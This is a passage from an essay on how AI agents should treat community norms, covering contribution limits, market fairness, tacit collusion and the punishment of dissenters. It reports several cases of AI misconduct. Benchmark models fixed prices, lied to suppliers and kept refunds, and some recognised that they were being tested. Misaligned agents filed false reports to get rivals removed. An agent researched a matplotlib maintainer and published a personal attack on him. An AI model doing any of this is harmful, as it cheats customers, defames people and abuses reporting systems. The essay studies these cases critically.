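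This argument is convincing where only the total number of requests matters. Even a considerate agent sees only its own request, not the thousand others that arrived that day. Only the community can count them all, though a developer can count those its own agents send. Both are better placed to set a limit than an agent trying to infer one from old behaviour.

Custom still matters when there are written limits. Wikipedia already required approval for bots, and Change My View already banned undisclosed AI, but neither rule prevented the breaches. A cap also doesn't ensure that a contribution is worth reading. An agent could stay within the cap and still use its one pull request to fix a problem that never occurs. To decide against sending it, the agent would need some understanding of what the project's members value.

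Until a community sets a limit, agents could do no more than a considerate person could do by hand, unless someone in the community agrees to more. At the tool library, the agent would not race other members for a tool at midnight. This would hold back some useful work, but maintainers who want more can invite it in one sentence. Keeping to a human pace is only a stopgap, because a thousand agents sending one request each can still overwhelm a volunteer.

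Existing records don't show how much limits and customs each contribute. GitHub's data shows a project's current settings but not when they changed, and projects that turn off pull requests disappear from samples of new pull requests. Treude and Baltes plan to compare projects that introduced restrictions with similar projects that did not. Researchers would also need reliable labels for agents' contributions and a record of the time volunteers spend on each. If a cap alone brought that time back to its earlier level without driving newcomers away, the case for written limits would be strong. Agents would need to follow the unwritten expectations as well if volunteers still spent their free time on useless requests that obeyed the cap.

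Researchers could test whether agents make norms harder to change by running the naming game with people and agents together. After each group settled on a letter, they would pay the human players more for agreeing on a different one, then measure how long the group took to switch. They would repeat this with different shares of agents, some adaptive and some committed to a letter. If groups switched more slowly as the share of adaptive agents grew, communities would have reason to limit the share of their members that are agents, even when every agent behaves politely.

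## Unwritten norms in markets

When sellers settle on a price, their customers have to pay it, whereas the letter a group settled on in the naming game made no difference to anyone else. Some market norms protect customers or make trade possible, while others enrich sellers at their customers' expense. An agent that buys or sells for someone has to tell them apart, often with instructions that cover only money.

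### What customers consider fair

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) asked 107 people in Toronto and Vancouver by telephone about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. The increase was unfair, according to 82 per cent of them. In another case, a shortage raised the wholesale price of lettuce by 30 cents a head and a grocer raised the retail price by the same amount, which 79 per cent found acceptable.

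Kahneman and colleagues explain both answers by a principle they call dual entitlement, which holds that customers are entitled to the usual price and sellers to their usual profit. A store may therefore raise its price to protect its profit, but not because a storm has left customers desperate for shovels. People objected most strongly to a landlord who added an extra $40 a month to the rent after learning that his tenant had taken a job near the house and so was unlikely to move. Of those asked, 91 per cent thought this unfair. A pricing agent with access to customers' data could do the same to thousands of people.

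Customers can punish unfair sellers by going elsewhere. In the same surveys, 68 per cent said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that an agent that charges an extra $5 a shovel after the storm could lose its owner customers for the rest of the winter. However, if the agent follows the norm and keeps the price at $15, the store may sell out by nine in the morning, leaving none for people who need a shovel more but arrive later.

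### How diamond dealers trust each other

Some norms make trade possible. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club make binding deals with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche". Members agree to take disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. The arbitrators apply the trade's customs, some written in the club's bylaws and others that dealers simply know. If a dealer doesn't pay what he owes within ten working days, the club posts his picture on the wall and informs diamond exchanges around the world. Dealers often buy on credit, so a bad reputation can ruin them.

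An agent could easily miss one of these customs. A buyer who wants a stone seals it in an envelope with his offer written on the outside, and the offer normally binds him until one o'clock the next day. If someone who saw the stone earlier then offers more, the written rules let the seller drop the first offer. By custom, though, the seller tells that buyer about the new offer and lets him match it. An agent that had read only the bylaws would take the higher offer immediately. It would break no written rule, but buyers might be slower to make its owner an offer next time.

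Exclusion can also enforce norms that have little to do with honest dealing. When Bernstein was writing, the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough diamonds and sold them in boxes at prices it wouldn't negotiate. A dealer who turned down his box wasn't invited back. The New York club faced an antitrust suit in 1951 over its refusal to deal with Germans after the Second World War, and later added a bylaw warning members against restraint of trade.

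An agent also cannot assume that the customs Bernstein described still hold. Richman reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among diamond merchants has eroded in recent years, and that they have lost confidence in their arbitration system as a result.

### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Sellers may also have an understanding that nobody undercuts anybody else. Suppose two vending machines stand side by side and their owners buy drinks at $1.50 each. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices are the same. At $2.15, each machine earns 50 × $0.65 = $32.50 a day. If one owner cuts the price to $2.14, that machine gets all 100 customers and earns $64. But suppose the other owner retaliates the next day, and the price at both machines falls to $1.55. Each machine then earns only $2.50 a day. Over ten days, the owner who cut the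 price earns

$64 + 9 × $2.50 = $86.50

and would have earned $325 by leaving it alone.

After a few such price wars, a pricing program can learn to stay at $2.15 without communicating with its rival. Economists call this tacit collusion. Customers pay 60 cents more for each drink than they would if the machines competed.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn to collude by trial and error in simulated markets. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models are already trained and take instructions in plain language, so a shop could start using one the same day.

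In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in repeated simulated markets. The models set prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate directly. Small, seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went. The models seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products instead divided the market among themselves.

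Markets pose a problem for any agent that learns norms from sanctions, because a price war is a sanction. Sellers respond to undercutting with a price war as reliably as members of a tool library give a cold look to someone who takes three drills. An agent could correctly infer that sellers in this market don't undercut each other, and by following that norm it would help them overcharge every customer.

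Competition law covers only part of the problem. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so two sellers who agree on a minimum price break the law, and having their AI agents make the agreement probably wouldn't excuse them. Sellers who watch each other and keep their prices high generally don't break the law, because they haven't agreed to anything. European Union law similarly requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". Since January 2026, California has prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, but this probably doesn't cover separate agents that arrive at high prices independently.

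### What agents do when told to make money

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well a model can run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and handles customer complaints, and its score is the money in its account at the end. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

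Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. In a later Arena game, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch (quoted in Reece, 2026). The models had started coordinating prices once they learned their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Customers were better off when GPT-5.6 Sol broke its promise, so an agent that simply learned to keep its word to other sellers would have served them worse.

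Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for newer models. The balances below are averages from games each model played alone, while the evidence on collusion comes from the Arena.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Did not collude, but lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
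| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Did not collude, but lied to suppliers and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Some of the lies were profitable. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The current supplier had refused its request for that price, but the new one agreed to it. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

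A model can behave well in one respect and badly in another, so a developer can't assume that one which refuses to fix prices will also pay its refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model, had stopped lying about refunds but still fixed prices, the reverse of Opus 5.5. Newer models didn't always behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, which came out after Opus 4.8, formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations.

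These models may not have believed their customers were real. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. A model that refuses to refund an imaginary customer might refund a real one, so the results are better evidence of what agents may do under pressure to make money than of how often they would do it.

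Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, moved the test to real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours, under written rules that included easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money, and they made only 12 sales in total, far too few to show how the agents would treat unhappy customers.

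### Agents that traded for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a more successful market that the company ran for 69 of its employees. Claude briefly interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. The employees' agents then bargained with each other for a week without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

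Anthropic also ran versions of the market that randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 to represent each person. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet people rated the deals as about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant an even deal.

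Customers can't walk away from an unfair seller if they don't notice the unfairness. If agents do most of the bargaining, the sanctions that Kahneman and colleagues found in their surveys may weaken, and an agent that behaves well only to avoid punishment will have less reason to do so.

In a market where AI agents traded on behalf of coworkers, being considerate didn't seem to affect people's earnings much. One employee asked his agent to be nice because he would be trading with coworkers, while another wanted his to start with very low offers. After Anthropic accounted for the prices people asked for, aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to what they paid or received. This was a friendly market among colleagues, though, and haggling may earn people more among strangers.

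### An agent that runs a shop

Suppose the tool library sells drill bits online to raise money and tells an agent to earn as much as it can. Two hardware shops nearby sell the same bits for $12. When either shop cuts its price, the other cuts further, and after a bad week both go back to $12. Both shops refund unopened packets, although neither has a written policy. A customer of the library has bought the wrong size and wants a refund, which no law requires.

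An agent that follows local norms by default would probably give the refund, but it would also learn to keep its price at $12. An agent that follows only stated rules and instructions has no reason to give the refund. If its rules include competition law, it would refuse to agree to a minimum price, but it could still stay at $12 because the other shops punish anyone who goes lower. It might therefore treat customers badly on both refunds and price.

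A supporter of local norms could reply that customers belong to the community too, so the agent should learn from them as well as from other sellers. That helps with refunds and snow shovels, where customers know what has happened to them, but much less with collusion. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people compare a price with the usual one because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just, and that they object less to an increase when competitors have raised their prices first. Customers who have paid $12 for a year may well consider that price fair.

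The refund norm passes the moral test because it protects customers at little expense to the seller. The norm against undercutting fails because it protects only the sellers' profits, so customers could reasonably reject it even if the shops sincerely support it. The agent should therefore pay the refund and compete on price.

The agent may find it hard to tell whether a high price is collusive, since $12 might be what drill bits are worth to people. It could ask whether it would still charge that price if the other shops couldn't respond. In the vending machine example, the agent would then cut its price from $2.15 to $2.14, so only the threat of retaliation keeps the price up. The agent also shouldn't propose or hint at a minimum price, or punish a shop for discounting.

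This can be expensive for the principal. Refunds on a few packets of drill bits cost little, but the vending machine's owner earns $2.50 a day instead of $32.50 if both machines compete. The example exaggerates the loss, because the machines sell identical drinks and customers will switch for a penny. Real shops differ in location and service, so they can usually compete without losing nearly all their profit.

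Vending-Bench doesn't show how much money an agent loses by behaving well. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and didn't lie, so a capable agent needn't cheat suppliers to do well, but it may be better at business than the other models. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, but giving up cartels can't explain the difference in the table, because those balances come from games without rivals. Running the same model with and without instructions to pay refunds and compete on price would be a fairer comparison.

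The library has no claim to money from a price-fixing agreement, because its managers couldn't lawfully make one themselves. Loyalty gives the agent a stronger reason to stay at $12 when there is no agreement, since the managers could lawfully charge that price themselves. The agent should tell the managers what it has noticed and why it plans to charge less. If they still want to charge $12, they can set that price themselves and answer for it to their customers, but the agent should not help the other shops keep prices up.

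## When enforcement punishes legitimate dissent

A shop that sells drill bits below the usual $12 can expect a price war, even though its customers are better off. People who break a bad norm are often punished in the same way as people who break a good one. This is a problem for an agent that learns norms from sanctions, because theory and experiments both suggest that a sanction is very weak evidence that a norm deserves support.

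### Why punishment can sustain almost any behaviour

In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve, argued that punishment can sustain any behavior in a large group, not only cooperation. Their reasoning applies to the tool library whose volunteers ignore newcomers with foreign names. Suppose, using invented figures, that going along with this practice leaves a volunteer 2 points worse off, because she feels bad about it and the library misses out on useful members. If the other volunteers would make her life unpleasant for answering the newcomers, leaving her 5 points worse off, she is better off going along.

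The other volunteers need a reason to scold, because scolding a colleague is awkward. If we count that awkwardness as a loss of 1 point, each volunteer would rather leave the scolding to someone else. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that people who punish benefit the whole group, and that members who cooperate but never punish can exploit them. Boyd and Richerson addressed this problem by assuming that punishers also punish anyone who fails to punish. If a volunteer who keeps quiet also loses 5 points, she will scold and lose 1 point instead. Once everyone complies, there is hardly anyone left to scold, so the norm takes almost no effort to maintain.

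Now suppose the norm is to answer every newcomer within a day, which also takes 2 points' worth of time and effort from each volunteer. The same penalties sustain this norm just as well, because the argument doesn't depend on whether the norm does any good.

An agent that sees a volunteer get scolded for answering a newcomer therefore has good evidence that a norm exists, but little evidence that the norm is worth having, because people trapped in a harmful norm would have scolded her too. Enforcement is still some evidence of a norm's value, since members may sometimes punish for good reasons that newcomers can't see, and groups with very harmful norms may lose members or fall apart.

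*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether real people punish those who merely fail to punish, as Boyd and Richerson assume. Boyd and Richerson's result also shows what a group could get stuck in, but not how often this happens. AI agents could make their assumption more realistic, though, because scolding takes agents little effort and they could check every member's record. If developers let agents enforce norms at all, they should at least stop the agents from punishing people for not punishing others.

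### How people come to enforce norms they reject

A norm can survive even if nearly everyone dislikes it. One reason is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most others support it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that Princeton students rated their comfort with drinking on campus at about 5 on an 11-point scale, on average, but guessed that the average student's was about 7. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, describe a similar finding from five vegetarian housing cooperatives, whose members overestimated support for dietary norms that people enforced in public and broke in private.

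Pluralistic ignorance on its own is fragile, because if one member breaks the norm and nothing happens, the others learn that nobody minds. To explain why some norms survive such a test, Centola and colleagues suggest that people who comply only to fit in worry about looking insincere, so they criticise others to appear committed.

In their model, 1,000 simulated people each have eight neighbours. A few true believers always follow the norm. Everyone else privately opposes it, with a strength of conviction S between 0 and 0.38. Let p be the share of a person's neighbours who are enforcing the norm, minus the share who are pressing people to break it. An opponent of the norm

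complies if p > S

and also enforces it if p > S + K,

where K is the extra effort of enforcing, set at 0.125, or one neighbour in eight. Suppose an opponent with an S of 0.2 lives next to three true believers who are enforcing the norm, and nobody nearby is resisting it. Then p is 3/8, or 0.375, which is enough to make her comply (0.2) and to make her enforce the norm as well (0.325). Her other neighbours now face more pressure, and some of them give in too.

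When everyone could see everyone else, five true believers had no effect on the other 995 people. They also failed when scattered at random among people who saw only their neighbours. But when the five lived close together, they could set off a cascade in which nearly everybody complied with the norm and enforced it. The norm would then have continued even if the true believers had left. Adding an equal number of opponents who never gave in made no difference.

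A larger number of true believers could be less effective. Under some conditions, five could start a cascade when 500 could not, because true believers stop enforcing the norm once they see enough compliance around them. This is probably also why the norm collapsed when the researchers let its enforcers come to believe in it. Links between distant neighbourhoods made cascades less likely, presumably because they weakened local pressure.

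In the model, agents could make matters worse because their K would be close to 0. If p is 0.25, about a third of opponents enforce the norm when K is 0.125, and about two-thirds do when K is 0. But a low K would also make it easier for opponents to push back at the start, so it isn't clear that cascades would become more common.

People who enforce a norm they dislike do so to look sincere, which agents may not need to do. But some people who want agents to follow local norms by default also want them to help enforce those norms. An agent trained to enforce whatever it sees others enforcing would respond to pressure much as the simulated opponents do.

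### Testing false enforcement

To test whether real people behave this way, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, asked 52 students to taste three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All the wine came from the same bottle, but cup C also contained vinegar. Each student first saw ratings, supposedly from four other tasters, that praised A but rated the identical B even lower than C. After the student rated the wines, a sixth taster gave A and B the same rating. The students then graded each other's tasting ability, half of them publicly and half anonymously.

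Of the 51 students in the final data, 27 rated B below A. These students gave the four who agreed with them better grades than the lone dissenter when grades were public, but preferred the dissenter when grades were anonymous. Some of the 27 may really have thought B tasted worse, since another 11 students thought it tasted better. But that wouldn't explain why they graded the dissenter differently when their grades were public.

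In a second experiment, 76 students graded a deliberately meaningless essay that they were told a Harvard philosopher had written. They gave it an average of 1.56 in private and 2.73 after seeing four others praise it, on a scale where an A is 4. As in the first experiment, students who praised the essay graded the lone critic lower than the others only when the grades were public.

Enforcement also misleads onlookers. In a third experiment, 45 students guessed what someone who had publicly praised the essay really thought of it. Their guesses averaged 7.7 out of 10 if that person had also given a critic a low grade, and 6.3 if not. An agent that takes enforcement as a sign of sincere support would make the same mistake.

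The groups were made up of strangers, and criticising someone carried no risk, so the effect might be weaker where enforcers risk a quarrel and stronger where people depend on the group's approval. People also seem to need some doubt about who is right before they go along with a group, and unwritten norms leave plenty of room for doubt. In a pilot, the students refused to agree when the four tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it.

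If false enforcement is common, an agent can't tell whether members endorse a norm by counting how many enforce it. It would learn more by asking them in private, which can also change what people do, as Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found in Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), they surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh. About 87 per cent privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but roughly three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

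The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Of these, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the other group, but there was no statistically significant increase in the number who had such a job. Signing up also didn't require a man to defy anyone in public. Where members would still punish someone for openly breaking a norm, publishing a poll may change private choices before it changes the norm.

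### When people punish cooperators

People can also be punished for doing more than their share. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who had contributed nothing. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if no one contributed, but any one player earned more by keeping their own tokens.

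The groups played ten rounds like this and ten in which players could also punish each other anonymously after seeing the contributions. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the player punished. The table gives average contributions in the three cities where students punished cooperators least and the three where they did so most. Here "cooperators" means players who contributed at least as much as the person punishing them.

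| City | Punishment of cooperators | Tokens contributed without punishment | Tokens contributed with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Low | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | Low | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | Low | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | High | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | High | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | High | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Across all 16 cities, the more students punished cooperators, the less their groups contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90). Revenge was probably one motive, since students punished cooperators more after being punished themselves in the previous round. Some may have resented generous players for showing them up, while others may have hoped to push contributions even higher. Students punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of things like fare-dodging. We can't infer how whole nations behave from samples of students,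 but the results show that the same power to punish can have very different effects in different groups.

In some cities, students punished people who matched or exceeded their own contributions as harshly as people who contributed less. An agent trying to learn the norm there by watching who got punished would have struggled to tell whether the group wanted people to contribute more or less. Dissenters can also be punished for holding themselves to a higher standard than their peers, like a volunteer who answers every newcomer and makes her colleagues look bad.

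### AI agents as enforcers

Agents can also use enforcement to harm their competitors. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated settings, where agents marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbot services or fished a shared lake. The agents received written norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products, and could report each other for breaking them. In the simplest version, any report immediately removed the agent it named, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

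Half of the agents in each simulation were misaligned. Some became misaligned through further training on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting. On social media and in the chatbot market, these agents filed many false reports, and well-behaved agents were removed almost as fast as misaligned ones. At the lake, their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for everyone else. Other misaligned agents had only been told to win at all costs. They filed so many false reports at the lake that most agents were removed within three rounds.

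Having a small language model check each report before removing anyone helped in all 12 combinations of setting and misaligned agent. But agents could keep filing false reports without consequences, so Ye and Steinhardt tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This was the best method in several settings where agents abused reports most, but it punished honest mistakes as harshly as lies. In one setting, it was worse than removing agents at random.

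The most dependable method gave each agent a reliability score:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker confirmed, f is the number it rejected, and k sets how heavily rejections count. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. A report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the agent it names, and the checker investigates once that total reaches 2/3. So one report from a new agent is enough to trigger an investigation, while reports from an agent that has filed many false ones are mostly ignored. Because each rejection counts for more than the last, a liar can't easily repair its score by mixing in some true reports. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

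The score measures how well agents report others, not how well they follow norms. An honest dissenter that openly breaks a norm would keep its score, but it could still be removed if another agent reported it and the checker confirmed the breach. When measuring their results, Ye and Steinhardt counted any agent with at least one violation as bad, so they would have counted a conscientious objector the same as a swindler.

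The score does more damage to a dissenter that reports others. Suppose the tool library used this system, and an agent reported a volunteer for ignoring newcomers with foreign names. The report is accurate, but the checker judges it by the library's existing norms and rejects it. With k set at 3, the agent's score falls from 0.67 to 0.33. A second rejected report lowers it to 0.17 and a third to 0.10. The agent would then need 36 confirmed reports to return to 0.67. If it saw someone stealing a drill, it would have to report the theft seven times before the checker looked into it, unless others reported it too.

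The library could avoid punishing legitimate dissent by lowering a reporter's score only when the report is factually wrong. If the facts are right but the reporter objects to the norm, the library could pass the report to a person and leave the score alone. Agents might then send that person too many accurate but trivial complaints, so the library would also need to limit how many each agent could send.

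Scores would be more dangerous if communities shared them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes "implicit social scoring" among the patterns that could emerge when AI systems interact, using social welfare as its example. If an agent loses credibility for objecting to how one library treats newcomers, every other library shouldn't ignore it too.

### Mistaking minority speech for abuse

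Automated moderation already misjudges whole groups of people. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The bias came partly from the people who labelled the training data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

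A 2021 study by Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues ran tweets through Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity. The tool rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults and reclaimed slurs in a friendly way, a convention everyone involved understands. The software had learned what such words usually mean elsewhere, so it treated speech that followed a local norm as a breach of a general one.

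Training a moderator on a community's past decisions would help it recognise such customs, but could also teach it to suppress criticism. In the study of removed Reddit comments, moderators of nearly every subreddit seemed to remove comments that criticised moderators. Some of those comments were probably just abuse, but an agent trained on these removals might delete a polite complaint about a norm before any member read it.

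There is less evidence on how agents treat each other. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), Manik and Wang found that nearly one post in five contained language encouraging other agents to act. These posts were more likely than others to draw replies warning against risky behaviour, and hostile replies were rare. Most people would want this sort of correction, but it concerns safety, which the models have had plenty of training on, so it doesn't show how agents would treat one that openly questioned a local custom. Ye and Steinhardt cite a less reassuring report that agents on Moltbook posted manipulative content to win upvotes from each other.

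### What makes dissent legitimate

Not everyone who breaks a norm and gives a reason deserves protection. A legitimate dissenter should be able to point to a wrong or a mistake that other members could recognise as a reason to object, even if they end up disagreeing. The standard has to be fairly low, because if dissenters had to be right, the people enforcing the norm would usually decide whether they were, and hardly any dissent would count. But the reason has to be about the norm, and the fence-builder's wish for four tools doesn't show that anything is wrong with the limit.

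Dissent should also be open. Someone who secretly takes four tools gives the other members no chance to reply and looks just like someone who doesn't care about them. Secrecy can be excusable for people who would otherwise face violence or lose their livelihoods, such as a couple from different castes in a village that would shun them. An agent rarely has that excuse itself, but its user might, so it shouldn't reveal her objections without asking her.

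Finally, the dissenter should leave others able to use the place. The agents on DseWiki would have failed this condition even if the wiki's norms had been terrible, because volunteers spent weeks cleaning up after them. But losing an unfair advantage doesn't count as harm. When a shop sells drill bits for less than $12, its rivals lose only the extra profit they made by not competing.

An agent that answers newcomers with foreign names and tells the library it is doing so meets all three conditions. So does someone on r/AskReddit who cites Wikipedia and explains why a source improves the answer. The fence-builder might have a good argument that the one-tool limit is too strict for people with big projects, and she can make it to the other members, but she can't empty the shelf to prove her point.

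A community doesn't have to give legitimate dissenters what they want. The moderators of r/AskReddit may still remove the comment, and a library may keep its limit after hearing the case against it. But neither should ban people for objecting or stop them from raising the matter again when they have something new to say.

### Free riders

Enforcers can reply that a community that tolerates breaches will lose its norms to free riders, and there is good evidence for this. When Herrmann and colleagues' students couldn't punish each other, contributions fell over time almost everywhere. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and nearly tripled them in Melbourne. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had successive groups of ten students play a similar game, in which punishment worked better the more players joined in. Later groups learned from earlier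 ones, through written advice or members who stayed on, and over time the groups began to coordinate their punishment of people who didn't cooperate.

AI makes this problem worse because an agent can come up with a plausible objection to any norm in a second, which makes it easier for a free rider to pose as a dissenter. Communities therefore can't rely too much on whether an agent has given a good reason. It is safer to look at what the agent has taken or prevented others from using, which is harder to fake.

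The argument about free riders justifies enforcing a norm when breaking it takes something from other members, as with the one-tool limit. It doesn't justify punishing people for criticising a norm or for contributing more than others. In the cities where students often punished cooperators, punishment didn't protect the shared project from free riders. Protecting dissenters may therefore help a community enforce its useful norms.

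### Safeguards

Communities can reduce the harm to dissenters by explaining why they are being punished. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019) and found that people who were told why moderators removed a post were less likely to have another removed later. Moderators chose when to explain, so the explanations may not have caused all the difference. But an explanation also gives a dissenter something to argue with, and it makes it harder for the people in charge to hide behind unwritten norms, as Freeman worried they would. An agent can write an explanation in a second, so developers have little excuse for letting it punish anyone without one.

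People also need someone to appeal to other than whoever punished them. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that groups need a clear and neutral way to settle what counts as wrong, and that in a democracy this process must also be open and accountable to members. It adds that such a process lets a group change its norms and still be able to enforce them. For example, countries that once didn't require seat belts now do. This is a good answer to the worry about free riders, because members can challenge a norm while everyone else keeps following it.

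Members should be able to appeal to a person, since a second copy of the same model would probably repeat the first one's mistake. If members may be afraid to speak up, the library could also hold an anonymous poll and publish the result. The poll could show that hardly anyone supports a norm, though majority support wouldn't make an unjust norm acceptable.

Penalties should depend on the harm done. Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that the arrangements that lasted usually started with mild penalties and increased them for repeated or serious breaches. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the only penalty was permanent removal, which is far too harsh for a first breach of an unwritten norm. Removal also prevents a member from telling the others they made a mistake. It makes sense to penalise each new lie more heavily,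 but not each repetition of an honest objection. At the tool library, a member who keeps taking four tools might lose her booking rights for a weekend, then for a month, but a member who takes one tool and keeps saying the limit is silly should face no penalty.

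## How an agent may object to a norm

A member who thinks the one-tool limit is silly will eventually tire of saying so, and her neighbours will remember if she is rude about it. An AI agent can repeat the same complaint without tiring, and it may have no neighbours to remember how it behaved. In February 2026, an agent's objection to a decision by matplotlib, the plotting library, showed what can go wrong.

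### The matplotlib dispute

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. On 10 February it had a pull request ready that replaced one method of combining arrays of numbers with a faster one. *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, reports that the first version made 52 replacements in 20 files. The agent cut this to nine replacements in four files before the project's automated checks passed.

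Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. Matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood any new code, and the issue was reserved for beginners as a "good first issue". Shambaugh described the events in a series of posts, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In a follow-up, he explained that he had found the possible improvement himself, and that he spent longer writing it up and measuring it than he would have spent making the change, because he wanted a newcomer to have something easy and useful to do.

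The agent then searched his contribution history and looked online for personal information about him. It published an attack of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. It claimed that AI threatened him, that he was insecure, and that he was protecting his "little fiefdom". Then it posted a link to the attack on the closed pull request. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), called this a "counterattack" and listed an appeal to matplotlib's maintainers as something to consider later.

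The agent soon apologised but left the attack online. In the copy of the apology kept by Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, it admits that it should have asked for clarification instead of escalating.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. In the statement, published on The Shamblog, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent "you should act more professional" but left it running for six more days. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the machine the agent ran on.

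Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a person was pretending to be an agent. According to another post on The Shamblog, the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. That suggests a program was running the account, but someone could still have told it to retaliate.

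### The written policy and the unwritten norms

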